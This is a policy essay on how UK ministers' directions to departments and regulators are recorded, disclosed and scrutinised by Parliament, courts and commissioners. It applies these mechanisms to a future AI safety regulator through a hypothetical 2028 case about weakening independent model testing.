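The top official in each department, usually called the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, sets four tests for a spending proposal. It must be lawful and properly authorised, meet the standards expected of public bodies, give good value for the country as a whole, and be feasible. A set procedure applies if a proposal fails any of these tests.

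1. The official explains the objection to the minister in writing and asks for a written direction.
2. If the minister still wants to go ahead, they order it in writing.
3. The official carries out the order, and responsibility for the decision passes to the minister.
4. The official promptly sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament. The auditor normally tells the Commons Public Accounts Committee.
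5. The department publishes the letters.

A department can delay publishing a direction if confidentiality is in the public interest, but the auditor still sees the papers at once. Under the rulebook, the department should disclose the direction's existence no later than in its next annual accounts, unless the matter must still be secret. In June 2020 the business secretary, Alok Sharma, directed his department to bid for OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company, after the department's acting permanent secretary had warned that taxpayers could lose the whole investment. Publishing that warning during the auction would have helped rival bidders, so the government published the letters after it had won.

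The Institute for Government has counted roughly a hundred of these directions since 1990. Ministers gave very few during the coalition government of 2010 to 2015 and close to 20 in 2020, many of them for pandemic schemes. So officials have kept putting their objections in writing even though they know the public will probably read them.

Publishing a direction doesn't stop a determined minister, but it lets the public see officials' objections. In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the permanent secretary at the Home Office, wrote that he lacked evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough people to be good value for money. Priti Patel, the home secretary, ordered him to proceed, and the public could read both letters within days. The government kept the policy until it lost the 2024 election, but opponents could quote the department's chief official, and Patel could not claim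 that the experts had agreed with her.

An older case shows why the auditor matters. In 1991 Sir Tim Lankester, the head of Britain's aid department, objected to paying for the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which he considered a very bad use of aid. Ministers overruled him. The public learned of his objection only after auditors investigated, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful. The Treasury then tightened the rules so that auditors would also see objections about value for money.

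The main weakness is that the procedure starts only if the official objects. In June 2015 the top official at the Cabinet Office asked for a direction before paying £3 million to the charity Kids Company, which closed days after receiving the money. The charity had received more than £40 million in government grants in earlier years without any official asking for a direction. Officials may hesitate to ask because doing so can damage their relationship with the minister.

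The procedure already covers the AI Security Institute's spending, because the Institute is part of a department. But it would rarely catch an order to evaluate models less. Cancelling an evaluation saves money, so it would probably pass all four of the procedure's tests even if it was dangerous. To adapt the procedure, an AI law could require the head of the regulator to object in writing whenever a direction would make it harder to meet the regulator's safety duties. The minister could then proceed only by a written order that answered the objection. The written objection would also supply the regulator's advice that is missing under section 44.

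### What the OECD recommends recording

Such letters record a minister's order but not the conversations before it. The OECD's *The Governance of Regulators* (2014) recommends that a statute spell out what a minister can direct an independent regulator to do, and when. Its later practical guidance, *Creating a Culture of Independence* (2017), deals more with everyday contact. It advises governments to publish what they expect of a regulator, and both sides to keep their contacts open enough for outsiders to see what passed between them.

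This advice is sensible but general, and the OECD cannot enforce it. A government can comply formally by publishing a bland statement of expectations while its advisers keep phoning the regulator. It is harder to decide which contacts a regulator should record. A log of every email from a department would be too long for anyone to read. An AI regulator could instead record any contact in which a minister, adviser or official expressed a view about a named developer, a particular model or a draft code still under discussion. Each entry would need the date, the people involved and what they asked for, and the regulator could publish the log every month.

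Ofcom already publishes many of its letters. A legal duty to list its contacts would also include calls and meetings, and Ofcom could no longer choose which contacts to leave out.

### Ways to disclose part of a secret direction

Excessive secrecy leaves people badly prepared for dangers they cannot see. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports a Lords committee's finding that the public "don't have a full picture" of hostile acts by Russia, China and Iran. Ministers can often publish something useful without revealing what must stay secret.

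The simplest method is a public notice that a direction exists. It lets MPs and journalists ask questions and stops a minister from denying that there was any instruction. But a notice that doesn't include the direction's content may start rumours about which developer it concerns.

A published summary might say that a direction concerns the security of laboratories that test models, without naming the laboratory involved or the source of the warning that prompted the direction. Because the minister could write a misleading summary, the statute could require the regulator either to agree to it or to publish a note saying that it disagrees.

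Financial regulation has useful examples of delayed disclosure. In autumn 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent more than £60 billion to the banks RBS and HBOS, because news of the loans could have started a run on them. It chose to tell the public in November 2009, after both had repaid. In the United States the law fixes the delay, and since 2010 the Federal Reserve has had to name banks that use its ordinary lending facility about two years after each loan. Banks know this when they borrow, and officials can't keep postponing disclosure to avoid embarrassment. A direction to an AI regulator could become public after 90 days unless the minister signed a new decision to keep it secret.

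A yearly count of secret directions discloses the least, but ministers can almost always publish one. Even from a count of zero, people learn that no secret direction is in force. Where an exact number might help an enemy, ministers can publish a range instead. The United States lets technology companies report secret national security demands in bands, such as 0 to 499. British ministers must already report regularly to Parliament on how they have used the Communications Act, so they could add a one-line count of secret section 5 directions.

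Ministers may prefer to tell a few politicians in private. Parallel Parliament (2026) quotes the letter in which Kanishka Narayan qualified his assurance to MPs about scrutiny of the Bill's secret directions. He wrote that MPs "could" read the directions in private reading rooms, or that ministers could brief individual shadow ministers. Either would be better than telling nobody, but he committed to neither, and a shadow minister who learned something alarming this way might be unable to mention it in public. The British record of secret directions under section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 is a reason to make access to this information a right rather than leave it to ministers' discretion.

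### A direction on a testing code, day by day

Suppose an AI Act copies section 44 of the Online Safety Act. In early 2028, the regulator wants to require that an independent laboratory repeat each developer's cyber-attack tests before the developer releases a frontier model. One developer complains to the minister that this would delay its next model by three weeks. Around the same time, an allied government warns that hackers are trying to steal unreleased models from such laboratories.

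Under section 44, the minister could direct the regulator to remove the independent tests from the draft code, for exceptional reasons of national security, and withhold the direction from publication.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the public learns | What Parliament learns | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | The developer writes to the minister | Nothing | Nothing | It knows what it asked for |
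| 1 March | The regulator submits its draft code | Nothing beyond the earlier consultation | Nothing beyond the consultation | Nothing beyond the consultation |
| 6 March | The minister gives a secret direction without reasons | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing officially |
| 9 March | The minister publishes a notice and lays it before Parliament | A secret direction about the testing code exists | The same | The same |
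| 20 March | The regulator publishes how it revised the draft | The independent tests have gone, but not why | The same | It will probably not need them |
| 22 March | The minister lays the revised draft | The new text | The new text, and the regulator's account of its changes | The new text |
| 30 March | Both Houses approve the code | The debate and the result | What the minister chooses to say | The independent tests will not apply |
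| 3 April | The regulator issues the code and has until 5 April to publish it | The final text | The final text | The date the code takes effect |
| 24 April | The code is in force | Developers may release models without independent tests | The same | It may release its model |

By 24 April the public knows that the minister weakened the code on grounds of national security. They don't know about the ally's warning or the developer's letter, so they can't tell whether the minister was protecting the laboratories or doing the company a favour. Parliament has voted without knowing about the warning or the letter. The minister may sincerely have had both reasons. Section 44 sets no date for releasing the rest, so the public might never find out.

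If the Act also required the regulator's written advice, a list of contacts and disclosure after 90 days, the notice on 9 March would state that the direction loosened the code and that the regulator had objected. The minister would have until 4 June to publish the direction or sign a new decision to keep it secret. By then the laboratories might have improved their security, leaving only the ally's identity to protect.

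On 4 June readers might learn that the regulator had suggested a safer option, in which the independent testers would work at the developer's offices and the model would never leave the building. They would also see the letter of 14 February. The threat would turn out to have been real, but the minister would have to explain why removing the tests was better than holding them at the developer's offices.

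Because of the delay, the disclosure would come six weeks after the developer was free to release its model. But the regulator's objection would have been public since 9 March, so MPs could have asked about it before they voted. If the minister had judged even the objection too sensitive to publish, a committee or judge cleared to read secret papers could have seen it.

### Whether publication stops people writing things down

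Officials often argue that publication makes the record less frank and less complete. A regulator's scientists may soften their advice or give it by telephone if they know that journalists will read it, and ministers may stop giving their real reasons if they know those reasons will become public.

Research gives this worry some support. In 1993 the public learned that the Federal Reserve had kept detailed records of its interest rate meetings, and the Fed began to release transcripts with a five-year delay. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that its policymakers voiced less disagreement afterwards. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the transcripts by computer and found that newer members conformed more but also came better prepared. They judged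 the overall effect to be positive. These policymakers knew that every word they spoke in a meeting would become public, whereas a duty to publish a direction, the reasons for it and one formal piece of advice would leave internal arguments private.

Evidence from Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which covers far more documents, is also mixed. In a 2010 book on the Act's effect on central government, Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover found little sign that it had stopped officials from keeping records. Some ministers and senior officials have said that it made them more careful about what they put in writing, but this effect is hard to measure from the documents that remain.

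People also avoid or lose records for reasons unrelated to publication. Rishi Sunak told Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic that he no longer had his WhatsApp messages from the period. Nobody had required him to publish them at the time.

Directions are more likely to be recorded if the person who keeps the record benefits from it. A permanent secretary who asks for a direction wants it in writing, because the letter shows that the minister is responsible if the scheme fails. The head of an AI regulator would have the same reason to record a minister's request if the statute made the head answerable for weakening a test without a written order. The minister might still prefer a telephone call, but the regulator's head would have to choose between refusing, writing the call down and taking the blame alone.

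Some advice would probably become more cautious if it were published. Authors who expect hostile readers add qualifications and remove blunt phrases, so a minister may miss how worried they are. The regulator's scientists could still speak frankly to the minister in a meeting, provided that their published advice reached the same conclusion.

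## Scrutiny by parliaments, courts and commissioners

In the 2028 example, MPs and peers approved the weakened testing code without seeing the developer's letter or the allied government's warning. Someone who had read both might have stopped the minister, or confirmed that the threat justified the change. Several British bodies scrutinise ministers, but each lacks something it would need to do this job.

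| Who | Can they read a secret direction? | Can they stop it? | When they usually act | Technical help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPs and peers, by voting | No | Yes, if the statute requires a vote | Before a code takes effect | None of their own |
| Select committees | Only if ministers agree | No | Months or years later | Specialist advisers |
| Courts | Yes, in a closed hearing | Yes, if it is unlawful | Weeks to years later | Expert witnesses |
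| Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes, within its remit | No | Months or years later | A small staff |
| Judicial commissioners | Yes, but only under surveillance law | Yes | Beforehand, or within days in an emergency | A panel of technologists |

### Votes in Parliament

Most British powers to make secondary legislation use one of two procedures. Under the affirmative procedure, a text normally needs the approval of both Houses before it takes effect. Under the negative procedure, a text stands unless either House rejects it within 40 days, and MPs get a debate only if the government makes time for one. With a few exceptions, neither House can amend a text under either procedure.

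The UK Parliament almost never rejects statutory instruments, the usual form of secondary legislation. *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the Lords Constitution Committee, cites a count by the Hansard Society, a research charity, of 16 rejections since 1950 out of more than 169,000 instruments, 11 by MPs and five by peers. That total includes instruments Parliament could not reject, because only about 1,200 of the 3,000 to 3,500 made each year before 2015 went through any parliamentary procedure. If that share held throughout, Parliament rejected about one in 4,000 of those it could have.

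Some of the rejections were not government defeats. An official list in Hansard (2002) records 17 Commons rejections since 1945, and ministers proposed six of them. An order on solicitors' fees fell in 1956 because its supporters failed to supply a teller, the MP who counts a side's votes.

Peers are more willing to resist, though they rarely reject regulations outright. In 2015 they refused to consider cuts to tax credits until ministers had done more work, and the government abandoned the cuts. More often they pass a motion of regret, which has no legal effect. In the debate on Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]* (2024), Lord Thomas of Gresford said they had passed nine in the previous two sessions and all the regulations had gone through unchanged. His Bill would have let the Lords withhold approval while the Commons reconsidered. Lord Hunt of Wirral, who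 then chaired the Lords committee that examines secondary legislation, supported him and said its members struggled with the volume. In 2026 the Lords agreed to try a weekly slot for these debates, with a limit of 60 or possibly 90 minutes each, according to Westminster Brief's *Procedure and Privileges Committee*.

The number of rejected drafts understates Parliament's influence, since ministers can withdraw a draft that they expect to lose. But a vote would catch a bad direction only if the fault were visible in the text. MPs cannot tell from the text that a developer asked for a change, or that the national security reason is weak. A government's majority is least likely to reject a partisan direction. An hour's debate would not help many members judge whether independent testing of a model matters.

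Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the minister only has to lay a copy of a direction before Parliament, which would not vote on it. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee would not routinely read these directions either, because its terms of reference, given in its *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026), cover instruments on which either House may take proceedings.

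Australia has a stronger rule, called disallowance, under which either House can cancel a legislative instrument. If a member gives notice of a motion to disallow an instrument and the House does not deal with the motion within 15 sitting days, the instrument lapses automatically. The rule does not cover ministers' directions to public bodies, because the *Legislation (Exemptions and Other Matters) Regulation 2015* excludes them from the definition of a legislative instrument. AUSPUBLAW's *Delegated Legislation and Democracy* (2020) criticised exemptions from disallowance because they also kept instruments from the Senate's scrutiny committee. The Senate has since let the committee examine exempt instruments, but senators still cannot disallow them.

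The exemption from disallowance makes sense for a minister's instructions about office leases, but much less for a direction that changes how a regulator treats a whole industry. An AI law could make such directions disallowable.

### Select committees

A parliamentary vote on a direction does not establish why the minister gave it, but a select committee can question the minister and the head of the regulator about this in public. The committee cannot cancel the direction, and ministers can refuse to hand over secret papers.

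Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of Ofcom, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that MPs' yearly questioning had affected how Ofcom thought about its business plan. But in its 2024 report on regulators, the committee concluded that scrutiny mostly responded to events. It cited draft research by the Institute for Government, which found that committees had called no evidence from 36 of 116 statutory regulators between 2020 and 2023. The Lords committee had examined seven of about 90 regulators in three years. The Food Standards Agency, whose work is closer to AI safety than a utility regulator's, said committees had asked it to appear relatively rarely.

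An AI regulator would probably get more attention than most regulators, because AI is constantly in the news. That attention may not extend to a direction issued without publicity, since committees are drawn to problems that are already public.

The committee recommended an independent statutory Office for Regulatory Performance to support Parliament with regular reviews. It decided against giving the job to the National Audit Office, which concentrates on value for money and lacks the staff to review every regulator. The Conservative government replied in May 2024, shortly before losing office, and its Labour successor said it would reconsider the matter. In a debate that September, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)* (2024), the minister, Baroness Jones, said the new Regulatory Innovation Office would not be the independent body the committee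 wanted. She said the government was considering a public register of regulators.

The proposed office would have been useful, but its main job was to monitor regulators. Unless its remit also covered ministers' instructions, it might have criticised an AI regulator for lax testing without discovering that a minister had ordered the lax testing. The committee also wanted parliamentary committees to question ministers alongside their regulators, but the business department, which was responsible for policy on regulation, sent no minister to the committee's own inquiry.

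In 2026 the same committee said that who should bear which risks is a political decision for the government, and that ministers must give regulators "political cover" if they want more risk, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulators should have greater “political cover” under plans to overhaul regulatory system*. The committee also wanted a few clear measures of each regulator's performance. For an AI regulator, such measures would let a committee ask specific questions. If the number of independent model tests halved after a direction, for example, the minister would have to defend the extra risk.

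The best idea in the 2024 report is for a parliamentary committee to place its own advisers inside a regulator. The Commons Treasury Committee did this in 2011 and 2013 at the Financial Services Authority, the financial regulator of the time, to check its reports on the failures of the banks RBS and HBOS. The advisers saw the papers, met the staff and read the drafts. A committee could do the same at an AI regulator after a controversial direction, using evaluators with security clearance. This would give the committee the expertise it needs and overcome much of the secrecy, but scrutiny would still come late, as it did when the Treasury Committee's advisers arrived years after the banks had collapsed.

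### Courts

Courts can quash a direction only if it is unlawful. The rule most useful against capture comes from the Padfield case of 1968. Dairy farmers in south-east England complained that the Milk Marketing Board's prices were unfair to them. The agriculture minister had power to refer the complaint to an investigating committee but refused, partly because he might have had to act on what it found. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a minister must use a power to promote the purposes of the Act that grants it. Some judges added that if a minister gives no reasons, a court may infer that there are no good ones. The committee then found for the farmers, but the government still declined to act.

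Seeking electoral advantage is an improper purpose too. In the late 1980s Westminster council, under Dame Shirley Porter, sold council homes in marginal wards, hoping the buyers would vote Conservative. The House of Lords confirmed in 2001 that this was unlawful. A minister who directed an AI regulator to block a critic's model, or spare a donor's, would break the same rule. But an auditor had to investigate for years to prove the case against Porter.

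Irrationality is harder to establish, because a claimant must show that no reasonable minister could have made the decision. A court that lacks the expertise to judge a cyber-attack test will hesitate to call a minister's choice absurd. A claimant can more easily show that the minister ignored something plainly relevant, such as the regulator's suggestion in the 2028 example of holding the independent tests at the developer's offices. This is another reason to require the regulator to put its advice in writing.

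A direction can also be unfair if the minister fails to consult people who have a right to be consulted, though national security can override that right. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government banned trade unions at GCHQ without consulting the staff. The House of Lords accepted that the staff would normally have had a right to consultation, but ruled for the government on the basis of a sworn statement by the cabinet secretary that consulting them risked disruption. The judges required only limited evidence that security was the real reason.

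How quickly an executive decision can be scrutinised depends mostly on how much of it is public. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament unlawful 27 days after the Queen approved it. The suspension was public, and the government produced no witness statement explaining the reasons for it. A secret direction to an AI regulator would take much longer to reach a judge.

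#### Who can sue

A claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter. In the 2028 example, the independent laboratories that lost the testing work and rival developers who had already paid for tests would both have one. Campaign groups sometimes qualify. The High Court let the World Development Movement challenge the Pergau dam aid because the issue was important, the group knew the subject and nobody else was likely to sue. In 2022 the court refused standing to another group, the Good Law Project, which was challenging the government's pandemic appointments. An AI safety charity with technical knowledge would have a stronger claim to standing than the Good Law Project did.

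A claim for judicial review must be made promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for it arise. If a minister gave a secret direction on 6 March and had to disclose it after 90 days, the public would first see it on 4 June, about two days before the deadline. A judge can allow a late claim, but an AI Act could remove the uncertainty over whether they would by starting the three months on the day of disclosure.

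The regulator would know about the direction from the start, but regulators seldom sue their ministers. The minister decides whether to reappoint the regulator's head and often sets its budget, and a lawsuit would damage a relationship both sides need for their other work. Some regulators, such as Ofgem, are government departments, and the Crown can't sensibly sue itself. Ofcom is a separate corporation and has more freedom to sue, but it would be spending its own funds to fight the people who oversee it. The Environment Act 2021 gets round the legal difficulty by expressly allowing the Office for Environmental Protection to take ministers and other public bodies to court. An AI regulator with the same right could at least make a credible threat to sue.

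#### Closed hearings

A court can consider secret evidence under the Justice and Security Act 2013, which works roughly as follows.

1. The government, another party or the judge proposes a closed procedure. The judge must be satisfied that a party would otherwise have to disclose material that could damage national security, and that closing part of the case serves the fair administration of justice.
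2. A government law officer, usually the attorney general, appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer, to represent the interests of the party who is shut out.
3. The special advocate reads the secret papers and argues for more disclosure. From then on, the advocate cannot discuss the case with that party without permission.
4. The judge hears the secret part in private and usually gives one judgment in public and another that stays closed.

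In the 2028 example, the judge and the special advocate would see the ally's warning. They might also see the developer's letter, since the government has a duty to be candid with the court. That could expose a favour to a company presented as a security measure. But the laboratories could not tell the advocate why the warning was technically implausible, because they would not know its contents. Special advocates have long complained that in practice they cannot call their own experts, which would be a serious handicap in a case about AI. The procedure covers only national security, so if the minister had withheld a direction merely to protect relations with a foreign government, the judge might have to exclude the sensitive papers from the case.

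A closed hearing also relies on the government telling the truth. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises an inquiry by the office that oversees state surveillance. MI5 had told the High Court and a specialist tribunal that it had neither confirmed nor denied to the BBC that a man known as Agent X worked for it, but an MI5 official had told a journalist that he did. The judges and the special advocates received the false account, and the BBC's own record of the conversations, which nobody inside the closed part of the case had, showed that it was false. An AI regulator's log of its contacts with ministers could expose false accounts in the same way, provided that it went to the court as well as to the government.

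### The Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee consists of nine MPs and peers, whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints. They can read highly classified material. According to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the committee chooses its own inquiries, and officials check its reports at length before publication.

The committee seems the natural body to read secret directions. On 10 February 2026 Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, asked twice what role it would have under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TheyWorkForYou, Kanishka Narayan replied that he expected "an appropriate channel of scrutiny in Parliament" but did not name the committee.

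Parliament had this argument before the Bill. In 2021 peers voted to have the security committee receive secret information about the government's new power to block company takeovers on security grounds. MPs removed the amendment, and ministers said the business select committee could do the job. The government argues that the security committee exists to oversee the intelligence agencies, not every department that reads intelligence. That was reasonable when few other departments took decisions on secret grounds, but it is a much weaker argument now that the culture department may be able to issue secret directions about power stations and data centres.

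If the committee saw both the direction in the 2028 example and the developer's letter, it could well spot a favour to industry, because members from rival parties would read the same papers. It could also tell Parliament that a direction had not needed to be secret. But it could not stop the direction, and the prime minister partly controls when it can work and publish. Its report on Russian interference reached Downing Street in October 2019 but was not published until the following July, after an election. After the 2024 election, the committee had no members until December. Still, its members can be more independent than the method of choosing them suggests. In 2020 they chose Julian Lewis as chair over the candidate Johnson was understood to want.

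The committee's access to independent technical help is weak. In 2025 it complained that its small staff depended on the Cabinet Office, one of the departments it oversees. The government's best AI evaluators, in the AI Security Institute, now work for the Cabinet Office too.

### Judicial commissioners

Judicial commissioners are serving or retired senior judges who must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants before they take effect. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the minister decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a commissioner then reviews that decision using the principles a court would apply. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can ask the chief commissioner to reconsider the warrant. In an emergency, most kinds of targeted warrant can take effect immediately, but they lapse unless a commissioner approves them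 within three working days.

The Act also requires this approval for national security notices, in which a minister orders a telecoms company to take steps to protect the country. These notices partly replaced section 94, so Parliament has accepted that a judge should check some secret ministerial orders, but it has never applied the idea to orders given to a regulator.

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives the figures for the main powers.

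| Type of warrant or request, 2024 | Considered | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception of communications | 3,059 | 3,058 | 1 |
| Targeted hacking of equipment | 3,036 | 3,028 | 8 |
| Bulk interception, hacking or communications data | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Holding large sets of personal data | 159 | 158 | 1 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 141 | 3 |

The commissioners refused 13 requests that year. They also sent 93 back with questions, and most were approved after the applicants explained or revised them.

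Either the commissioners approve nearly everything with little scrutiny, or officials prepare sound cases because they know a judge will read them. The figures fit both explanations, but the 93 queries suggest that the commissioners do some real checking. A similar check would probably have caught the faulty GCHQ directions under section 94, which no judge had to approve.

This system's main strength is speed. In 2024, 565 of the approved hacking warrants were urgent. If the minister in the 2028 example had needed approval for the direction of 6 March, a commissioner could have decided by 9 March, the day the public learned of the direction.

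The commissioners also get technical advice from the small Technology Advisory Panel, which in 2024 had a chair, the computer scientist Dame Muffy Calder, and five other members. The panel helped to define which uses of AI in surveillance the commissioners should oversee, and its members joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ and elsewhere. This work does not prepare them to judge whether a frontier model can help somebody build a weapon. A panel for AI directions would need people who had tested models for that ability, and it would have to exclude anyone with a stake in the developers concerned.

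A commissioner would be good at catching directions that are poorly justified on security grounds or needlessly secret. Proportionality is the useful test because it requires the minister to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. Section 44 of the Online Safety Act has no such test, so an AI law that borrowed the section would have to add one.

Capture would be harder to detect, because the minister's department writes the application and nobody argues the other side. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has found that it depends heavily on what it is told. MI5 gave IPCO the same false assurance about Agent X that it had given the courts. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give IPCO documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and IPCO received them only in September 2024, after a change of government. The remedy is for the AI regulator to send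 its objections and its record of contacts straight to the commissioner, instead of through the minister.

The commissioner would not decide how much risk the country takes with AI, although some politicians will object that an unelected judge should not have that power. A minister who openly preferred faster releases to more testing, on a ground that Parliament had allowed, should get approval, and voters could then judge the choice. The more practical danger is that ministers would cite the approval as proof that a direction was wise. The law should therefore limit the check to directions that loosen a safety requirement or that the minister wants to keep secret, and require the number of refusals to be published each year.

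A watchdog's independence also depends on who controls its funding. The home secretary, who signs many of the warrants, also sets IPCO's budget, and cut it by about 4% to £15.31 million for 2025/26, although IPCO's workload was growing. The National Audit Office is better protected because a cross-party commission of MPs decides its funding. Its head, Gareth Davies, told the Lords committee that "government cannot determine our resources".
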